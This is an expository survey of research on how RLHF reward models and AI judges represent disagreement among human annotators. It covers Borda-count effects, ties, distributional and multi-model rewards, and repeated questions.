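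If some set of scores reproduces every share, training with enough data will find it. Such scores exist only if the odds multiply. For example, if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1.

People can disagree even when the fit is perfect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes three equally common types of reader, whose utilities depend on a summary's length.

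| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly favours short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly favours medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If each type of reader votes according to the Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary gets 50.3% of the vote against either of the others, and the short and long summaries tie. Scores of 0 for short, 0.013 for medium and 0 for long reproduce these shares exactly. A population of readers who barely cared about length would produce the same shares. The reward model ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average utility.

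*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that such rankings follow the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they outrank. Here, a response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response drawn at random. The result assumes that the reward model is trained on unlimited votes over evenly sampled pairs and can assign any scores. It covers votes affected by "hidden context", the paper's term for anything that influences a vote but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is.

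Borda count reflects how often a response wins and largely ignores how much the result matters to each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The minority who need the money lose far more than the majority gain. When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, Borda count and average utility produce the same ranking. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons are available.

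One test of pooling used real data in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't show which instruction an annotator had followed. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the pooled model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes did so 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness votes did so 52.4% of the time. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so discarding half the data wouldn't have solved the problem.

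*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can pass over an option that would beat every other option head to head. The ranking also depends on the mix of responses in the data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users give three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the sample, the fitted ranking puts the second above the first. At 4%, it puts the first above the second, even though users' preferences are the same.

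Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they estimated rewards from a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car. With even sampling, Borda count ranked the third of the four possible answers first, although it was each political group's second or third choice. A modest change in the sampling produced a different winner. Survey answers are a rough substitute for preferences over chatbot responses, but the distribution of opinion came from real respondents.

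Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this kind of pooling can lose. Their utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number s sets how sharply votes depend on them. At s = 5, a person with the largest possible gap in utility picks their favourite 99.3% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison at this setting, then for any training method there is some population whose best response has about 2.5 times the average utility that the method achieves. For standard RLHF, the worst case is at least about twice as bad when s is large, and it can grow exponentially with s if the model has to stay close to its starting point. These worst cases don't predict what happens in a typical dataset.

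### Aiming for the population average

A developer who must give everyone the same model could aim for the highest average utility instead of trying to explain each split in the votes. Shirali and colleagues argue for this target on the grounds that votes don't fix the zero point of anyone's utility. Adding a constant to one person's utilities changes no votes and doesn't affect which model has the highest average, but it could change which model maximises the utility of the worst-off person.

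However, they prove that anonymous votes don't reveal the ranking by average utility. If we multiply everyone's utilities in any population by 100 and add indifferent people until the original group is 1% of the total, every response keeps the same average utility, but every vote share now falls between 49.5% and 50.5%. With larger multipliers, the votes of all populations split practically evenly, whatever their averages were. Shirali and colleagues offer an approximate correction, which requires a second vote from the same person.

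Aouad and colleagues learn more from anonymous votes by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Deviations in the two directions then balance on any pair, so the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Their sign estimator trains the reward model to agree with as many votes as possible, rather than to match the size of each majority.

Standard training is designed to match it, which reduces the influence of people with firm views. In the weighted average that pooling recovers, an annotator's weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing the first response. This product is 0.25 for someone who chooses by coin toss and less than 0.05 for someone who picks the same response 95% of the time.

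Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people calibrated to real ones, without requiring symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human-feedback datasets, on which the method predicted preferences more accurately than standard training and several methods that model groups of users separately. An error of 41° is still large, but the method requires no extra data from annotators.

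The symmetry assumption rules out cases like the Pell Grant. Suppose 70% of people prefer one option by 1 point and 30% prefer the other by 4. The second option has the higher average utility, but the first gets about 52% of the vote. Standard training picks the first option, and so does the sign estimator, because it follows the majority.

Cara and Dan do satisfy the assumption, since their weights on compliance lie equally far from the average in opposite directions. With suitable data, the sign estimator would recover weights proportional to their average, but it would recover the same weights from two people who were both indifferent about compliance. Similarly, Ana and Ben have the same average as two people who agree on weights of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.45 for brevity.

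The cause of a split vote matters when the developer is deciding whether to look for a better response, announce a policy or allow different behaviour for different users. Average utility can't guide that decision because it is the same whether users are indifferent or disagree with each other. If the developer only wants the single response with the highest average utility, the cause makes no difference.

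### Wishes that span many prompts

So far, a person's opinion of a response has depended only on that response and its prompt. But people can also care about how a model behaves across many prompts. Suppose Lena wants a chatbot to treat two political parties alike, either by joking about both or by refusing to joke about either. She is asked to compare a joke about party X with a refusal. The joke is the fair response if the chatbot also jokes about party Y; otherwise the refusal is. She can't tell from the comparison whether it jokes about party Y, so her wish for fairness gives her no reason to pick either response.

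Suppose Lena gives equal treatment a weight of 0.9 and party loyalty a weight of 0.1. She enjoys jokes about X and dislikes jokes about Y. Equal treatment favours neither side of any single comparison, so loyalty determines all her votes. She chooses the joke about X and the refusal to joke about Y.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Equal treatment | Loyalty | Lena's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes about both parties | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
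| Jokes about neither | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Jokes about X only | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Jokes about Y only | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

A reward model that fits Lena's votes perfectly leads to a chatbot that jokes only about X, which gives her a utility of 0.10 when she could have had 0.95. Here the developer has misread a single person, and knowing which votes are hers wouldn't help.

Flanigan and Si work through a case with the same structure, in which a rule allocates two goods between two people, one of whom is a family member. They prove that single comparisons contain no information about the weight of a priority when, on every question, the possible behaviours elsewhere favour the two sides equally often and by equal amounts. The weight could be anything from 0 to just under 1. The theorem also applies to prompts and responses.

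The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every way the chatbot might behave elsewhere. If Lena knew that the chatbot already joked about Y, fairness would give her a reason to choose the joke about X. But a developer who didn't know her reason could easily conclude from her vote that she likes jokes about X.

When the balance is less exact, the votes contain some information about the wish, but standard training can misinterpret it. In another of Flanigan and Si's examples, someone wants one of two recipients to get slightly more than half of the benefits. When asked about one good at a time, this person always leans towards the same recipient, and the fitted rule gives that recipient everything.

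Lena could express her wish by comparing whole patterns of behaviour. For example, she might compare one page where both requests get a joke to another where one party gets a joke and the other gets a refusal.

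## How reward models score ties and split votes

Vote shares can't show why annotators split, but a reward model's scores might at least reflect the split. If the reward model gave nearly equal scores to the two responses in a divisive pair, RLHF would do little to push the language model towards either one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models score divisive pairs this way, using individual votes from two public datasets whose earlier releases gave only one combined label per pair.

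### Which pairs divide annotators

In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They either called a tie or chose a response and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000 pairs, scoring both responses from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. They also rated separate attributes and wrote justifications, but Zhang and colleagues used only the overall scores, treating a difference of 1 point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

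"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" calls a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant rather than slight. Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In a MultiPref test set of 500 pairs, 178 were diverging, but only 74 of those had significant preferences for both responses.

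If most annotators preferred one response and the rest called a tie, Zhang and colleagues treated the preference as agreed. Disagreements between a tie and a preference are common. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. Among the five whose judgments agreed most, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a preference, and when two people both preferred a response, they usually chose the same one.

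To find out what divided annotators, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well. A pair can belong to several categories, so the percentages below add up to more than 100. Zhang and colleagues don't say which categories involve opposition, so the last column is an interpretation of their descriptions and examples.

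| Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | 20% | 22% | Different readings of the prompt |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Different preferred amounts, or difference in weights |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Different preferred amounts |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Different preferred amounts |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Difference in weights, or opposition |
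| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% | Opposition |
| Refusal over capabilities | 4% | 4% | Difference in weights |
| Comply vs. refuse | 5% | 4% | Opposition |
| Refuse vs. refuse | 20% | 0% | Difference in weights |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% | Missed mistakes, or difference in weights |

One underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the database in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Annotators who disagreed may all have wanted the user to get whichever response the user had in mind. In the capabilities category, a user asked for "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". One response said the expression was impossible to evaluate, and the other offered a possible interpretation. A response that just answered 20 would probably have pleased everyone.

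Annotators disagree over style far more often than over whether to help, although safety also causes a good deal of the disagreement in MultiPref. These frequencies are rough because the samples are small. Researchers labelled the causes by reading the pairs afterwards, without asking the annotators why they voted that way.

Disagreement in the same data may also come from unreliable annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator in the two datasets and gives less influence to those with low scores. In MultiPref, the average score was 0.646, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Some annotators are surely careless, but a person who consistently prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones can also look unreliable if reliability means siding with the answer the method infers to be right.

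### One score per response

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every vote. They then recorded the probability each model assigned to its higher-scored response winning, where 0.5 is a tie.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
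|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, significant on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The models gave diverging pairs score gaps similar to those for agreed preferences. On MultiPref, the gaps were largest for the pairs people disagreed about most sharply. Agreed ties got smaller gaps, so the scores carry some information about indifference.

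Majority labels have this effect because they record a 3 to 1 vote and a 4 to 0 vote identically. Training on every vote makes the model less decisive about every pair. Pairs on which nobody dissented get a prediction of 0.67, almost the same as the 0.66 that would be reasonable for a pair that splits 3 to 1 or 2 to 2.

Zhang and colleagues also used the size of the gap between two responses' scores to detect split votes, assuming that a small gap means a split. They measured the detector's success by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random diverging pair above a random non-diverging pair. Guessing scores 0.5. Single-score models got between 0.44 and 0.49 across both datasets, slightly worse than guessing, whether they were trained on majority labels or on all the votes.

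When answers are truly tied, small differences in their scores are harmless. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes questions with several equally correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and keeps the correct answers closer to each other than to the wrong ones. Training with such a model rewards correctness more than it rewards one particular correct answer. For example, given the prompt "Name a prime number below ten", a model could score 7 slightly above 3 and still pass if it scored 4 much lower.

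Open-ended requests are harder because they have no answer key. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to such requests and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models and several AI judges. The match was clearly worse for responses that people considered similar in quality and for those on which people disagreed. Part of this drop is expected, because correlations usually fall when a sample leaves out the clear-cut cases. But the drop still matters, because in close or disputed cases a reward model can steer a language model towards one acceptable answer and away from others.

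### AI judges on split votes

Developers often replace human annotators with a language model prompted to compare two responses. Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge on MultiPref, where it picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs with diverging preferences and 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, though the first rose to 65.0% for pairs with significant preferences on both sides. The judge picked a winner less often when annotators agreed on a tie, in 42.6% of those pairs on MultiPref and 51.9% on HelpSteer2.

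The judge also tended to favour compliance over refusal. In MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Between two refusals, the judge favoured one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over one that flatly declined. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. In six cases where the prompt was underspecified and one model asked for clarification, that model lost five times.

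These preferences penalise developers who have thought about disagreement. A developer might decide that the model should refuse whenever a sizeable minority would object, or that it should ask users to clarify ambiguous requests. Either policy can lower the model's benchmark score even when the policy works as intended. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of tests of general ability.

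LLM judges may do better when they can express doubt. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models and three human annotators questions about court opinions, with "hard to say" as an option. The less the humans agreed on a question, the more often the models chose that option. Legal interpretation is very different from chat preferences, but the result suggests that a judge's decisiveness depends partly on the task and the answers available.

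A judge's ties may also result from its rating scale. *IdeaReward* (2026) found that AI judges who had to rate research ideas in whole numbers often gave equal scores in more than 40–60% of comparisons, while reward models with decimal scores tied far less. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct scores and so rated 67% of pairs as equal. The researchers took 3,662 of those ties in which a reference score favoured one response and asked the judge to compare the two responses directly. It named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. A developer who read these ties as indifference would have been wrong about most of them.

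Studies often compare a judge's agreement with the pooled human label to the agreement between individual humans. This favors the judge, because pooling removes some of the individual noise and makes the label easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrects this by measuring humans against a matched baseline. Judges had seemed to equal or surpass humans on contested items, but after the correction humans led overall on all three benchmarks.

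Another approach is to have the judge predict the vote share. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to do this even when each pair had only one vote. If the judge gives probability p to a win for B, it earns

1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer B. A judge who always answers 1 earns 0.70 on average, one who answers 0.5 earns 0.75, and one who answers 0.7 earns 0.79, which is the maximum. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true share, although it never sees that share in training.

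For one judge, this training reduced the average squared error in the predicted share from 0.126 to 0.076. Rescaling the untrained judge's probabilities by a single fitted number takes much less compute and reduced the error to 0.084. The votes in training and in this test came from another language model playing various personas, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a judge can predict real disagreement.

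### A mean and a spread for each response

A reward model can also represent disagreement directly. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. In its simplest version, the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. The chance that A wins is then

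P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it wins 64% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness votes. They calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between the responses' means, with hidden context accounting for the rest. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the mixture. They also judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises responses that might be very bad by one of the two standards. This cut the rate of preferring harmful responses on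 trick prompts from 25.1% with the ordinary pooled model to 13.4% with a version that spreads probability over a fixed set of score levels. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

However, binary choices provide little information about the spread. A 64% vote share could also mean that both spreads are 0.5 and A's mean is only 0.25 higher. When the means are equal, the formula gives 50% whatever the spreads are, so an evenly split vote provides no information about the spread, even though this is the case where a developer most wants to know it.

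Zhang and colleagues addressed this by using ties and strengths of preference. Their model also outputs a mean and a spread for each response, and training then takes four steps:

1. Work out the distribution of the difference between the two scores. Its variance is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where the correlation ρ is higher if more annotators called the pair a tie. The correction allows for the fact that someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other.
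2. Cut the distribution into answers. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.
3. Read off the predicted share of annotators giving each answer.
4. Adjust the model to bring these shares closer to the actual ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Two pairs with the same mean difference in scores now look quite different if the standard deviation of that difference is 0.5 for one pair and 2 for the other.

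| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 68.3% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

The developer flags a split when the spreads are large relative to the gap between the means. This detector reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, against 0.549 and 0.573 for the 2023 method. It also picked the preferred response as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model, while the 2023 method was less accurate. The best result, 0.648, came from a model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores and looked for responses likely to get both 1s and 5s. Even that detector would rank a diverging pair below a non-diverging one about 35% of the time. Some of the improvement over the 2023 method probably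 comes from using ties and preference strengths, which the older method ignores.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

Most preference datasets have no strength ratings, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise choices alone can't determine the means and spreads. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the predicted votes, as with Bradley-Terry scores, but in this model neither does multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number. The problem is worse in practice because a typical prompt has only two responses, so one vote share has to determine two means and two spreads. The model can narrow them down only by generalizing from other prompts.

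Their solution is to ask two further questions about each response on its own: is it better than a low bar, and is it better than a high one? If the bars are at τ₁ and τ₂, and shares q₁ and q₂ of the judgments put the response above them, let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

With the low bar at −1 and the high bar at 1, a response has a mean score of 0 and a spread of 1 if 84% of judgments place it above the low bar and 16% place it above the high bar. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. Training combines these anchor labels with the ordinary votes.

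Adding anchors to a small Llama model trained on MultiPref votes raised its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. It also weakened the strong correlation between the means and spreads. On a second benchmark, one anchored version scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a plain Bradley-Terry model.

Fang and colleagues made the anchor labels in these experiments by applying two thresholds to scores from an existing reward model or an AI judge, not by asking a crowd of annotators. Some of the gain may therefore come from information about quality in the stronger model's scores. The spread estimated from these labels also may not match the spread of human opinion. Asking several people the same two questions would better test whether anchors can measure disagreement.

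### Equal spreads, different remedies

A normal distribution has a single peak, which suits a population with mild differences better than one with two camps. Cara's and Dan's utilities for the compliant response are 0.90 and −0.70. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would peak at 0.10, far from both utilities. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of one peak. Its model refines random noise into a score, and repeating this many times gives a sample of scores whose distribution can have any shape. The samples showed several peaks more often as human disagreement increased. When the training data contain only pairwise choices, though, the method has to use artificial target scores set a fixed distance apart.

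A developer who knew the distribution perfectly still couldn't tell whether one response could satisfy everyone. Suppose Mia and Noah compare a compliant response with a refusal that differs only in compliance, and the model can't improve anything else. Their utilities for these two responses are the same as Ana's and Ben's for A and B.

| Response | Ana or Mia | Ben or Noah | Mean | Standard deviation |
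|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, or the compliant response | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.630 | 0.150 |
| B, or the refusal | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.635 | 0.075 |

A high variance shows that people differ about a response, but not which attributes they differ over or whether they would agree about a response that nobody has written yet. Response C would be better for both Ana and Ben than their favourites. Mia and Noah, however, have opposing weights on compliance (0.22 and −0.23), so changing compliance to suit one of them makes the response worse for the other.

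### Several reward models at once

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a small set of reward models, each with its own consistent ranking of responses. The set is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the weighted share of reward models that favour a response equals the share of annotators who do. If 70% of annotators prefer A, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. A single reward model that picks a side would have a squared error of at least 0.3², or 0.09, on that pair.

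Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard in general, even for one prompt. But Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. They also prove that removing reward models that represent extreme views worsens calibration by a limited amount.

To build a set of reward models, researchers train one model on the vote shares, then train the next on the error that remains on each pair. They readjust all the weights after each addition and repeat. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four models were often enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always picks a side. Gains tapered off after about six models. This comparison favors the set, because a single ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also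 represent a split vote by outputting a probability such as 0.7.

Besides giving a probability, a set of reward models can be used to evaluate a third response. If one model has Ana's weights and the other has Ben's, the set is calibrated on A and B, and both models score C highest. The developer could then train towards C. When the models don't agree on a best response, Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting them choose a model that suits them, or sampling among the models. For highly contested topics, they think a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

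However, the models in the set need not correspond to real people, and Halpern and colleagues aim only to find a set that fits the vote shares. If we replaced Ben's model with a model of the person who votes like Ben but prefers less accurate answers, the set would be just as well calibrated on A and B, but its two models would differ on C.

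## Ties, repeated questions and other richer answers

Two sets of reward models can match the same votes and still differ about response C, so a developer who wants to know why people split needs more information from them. With the same pair of responses, the developer can add a button for ties, show the pair again a few days later, ask how strong the preference is, or time the answer. Adding a third response takes more effort but can reveal more.

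### Models with ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties more than fifty years ago. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie whenever the difference falls below a threshold c. With d = r(A) − r(B) as the gap between the scores,

P(A wins) = σ(d − c) and P(B wins) = σ(−d − c),

and a tie gets the remaining probability. Davidson, in 1970, wanted ties to leave the odds alone. If A would win a forced choice by 2 to 1, then A should also win twice as often as B among people who don't call a tie. That requirement, plus an assumption about how ties thin out as the gap grows, leads to

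P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν),

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, chose c ≈ 1.10 and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

| Gap d | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
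| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% |

Developers often discard ties. Meta, for example, removed pairs of similar responses before preference training for Llama 3. Chatbot rankings have sometimes counted a tie as half a win for each side, which makes 100 ties indistinguishable from 100 strong preferences split evenly between two chatbots. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) replaces this rule with tie models.

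Chen and colleagues put both formulas into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse, because the method treats one response in each tied pair as the winner. The versions with the tie formulas avoided this decline. They push the two scores in a tied pair together, and the trained model stays closer to its starting point.

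The ties in these experiments weren't human judgements. For translation, the researchers used the two outputs with the closest automatic quality scores as a tied pair. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which applies a tie model to reward learning, likewise leaves datasets with human-labelled ties to future work.

A single score per response also limits what a tie model can represent. In both formulas, every pair with the same score gap has the same expected share of ties. If half the annotators firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the fitted scores will be equal and the model will predict many ties where there are none. A developer can look for such splits by comparing the predicted share of ties with the actual share. Davidson's model makes this easier because, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026)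 points out, it separates whether people choose from which response they choose. The developer could let ν vary from pair to pair without changing the odds between A and B. In the Rao-Kupper model, moving the threshold changes both the share of ties and those odds.

### One button for two states of mind

Saravanan and colleagues prove that when annotators have a tie button, the share who press it equals α, the share with no binary answer to give. They also prove that μ, the overall lean, is the share choosing the first response minus the share choosing the second. If 30 of 100 annotators choose the first response, 30 choose the second and 40 press the button, α is 0.4 and μ is 0. Persistent disagreement, τ, could still be anything from 0 to 0.6, because the 60 who chose a response may have firm preferences or may have picked almost at random.

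The 40 ties are ambiguous too. Jo would press the tie button for the two paraphrases because she is indifferent, and she might also press it for the dose and the referral because she is torn. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single tie button reveals only the combined total of the two kinds of answer, while separate buttons reveal the share of each. The labels could be "I don't mind which" and "I have strong reasons for both".

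People do show signs of being torn. Flanigan and Si coded transcripts of 20 interviews for signs such as back-and-forth reasoning, hedging, self-correction and discomfort. The interviews came from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three choices between possible recipients. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on two or more choices. One participant, who had to choose between 10 more years of life for a recipient with a dependent and 20 for one without, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Few comparisons of chatbot responses are this hard, so the rate among ordinary annotators is probably lower.

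### What forcing a choice costs

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the damage done by making people choose when they are indifferent or torn. They simulated 40 people by drawing a set of weights over five features for each. A learning algorithm picked informative comparisons and estimated the weights from the answers, assuming that they followed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people resolved their indecision in one of four ways: as the model assumes, by tossing a coin, by following their most important priority that favoured either candidate, or by picking the candidate most like themselves.

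| When undecided | Average utility lost | Utility lost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a share of the difference in utility between the best and worst candidates. When people followed the model, the error in the weights was negligible. In the other three conditions, it was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. The average losses stayed small because slightly wrong weights usually pick the right candidate. But the errors matter to a developer who needs the weights themselves to learn why people split. In 38 of 40 runs, people who followed their top priority looked more single-minded than they were.

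The algorithm learned much faster when people could report indecision, because these reports bound a person's weights from above and below. Suppose a developer knows that the dose is better by 0.9 on helpfulness and the referral by 0.8 on caution, but doesn't know Jo's weights, which add up to 1. If Jo has to choose and picks the dose, her weight on helpfulness is probably above 0.47. Suppose instead that she reports being torn, and that being torn means the difference between the two weighted advantages is less than a quarter of their sum. Her weight on helpfulness then lies between about 0.35 and 0.60.

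With both indecision thresholds at 0.4, the algorithm that used these reports brought the total error in the weights, on a scale that runs to 2, below 0.05 after roughly 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. Forced choices left an error of 0.16 even when people resolved their indecision exactly as the model assumes. Dropping every question a person couldn't answer left a larger error, 0.34, because the dropped questions aren't a random sample. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

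Separating indifference from inner conflict made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so one button is enough to estimate a person's weights. The developer still needs two buttons to know whether a better response would be worth writing. The simulated people reported their states honestly, apart from some noise, but real annotators might press the button to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The gains may also shrink if an algorithm isn't choosing the questions.

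### Asking the same person again

A repeated question separates lasting preferences from noise. Score a vote for the first response as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. Two votes differ with probability (1 − the average of their product)/2. For two different annotators that average is μ². For one annotator asked twice, it is the average of m², where m is the annotator's own average answer, and this equals μ² + τ. Subtracting one probability from the other gives the result of Saravanan and colleagues:

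disagreement between annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ/2.

If two annotators each pick their favourite 80% of the time and share the same favourite, they disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answer. If they have different favourites, they disagree with each other more often than with their own earlier answers.

| Population | Disagree with each other | Disagree with themselves | τ |
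|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer A, each choosing it 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| Half prefer A and half B, each choosing their favourite 80% of the time | 50% | 32% | 0.36 |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The method assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment. If annotators choose at random, remember their choice and repeat it to look consistent, they never disagree with themselves and τ appears to be 1. Delaying the second question and reversing the order of the options make this less likely, but a long delay also gives people time to change their minds, which makes real preferences look like noise.

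Repeats also can't separate people who have no preference from people who answer unreliably, since both would produce the last row of the table. Asking the tie question twice would help. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated answers can be used to tell whether the same people abstain each time and whether those people otherwise lean one way.

A high τ doesn't establish that people hold different values. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Annotators agreed much less with each other about overall similarity, scoring 0.373 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They seem to have had stable but different ideas of what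 "similar" means. Preference data could contain the same kind of disagreement if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

### Votes without a stable preference

Some people answer without having a preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. In 136 of the 683 cases (20%) where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

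The researchers then judged what had probably gone wrong in the 44 cases where the prompt and response were exactly the same and the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Likely explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A routine greeting |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| A mistake in the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
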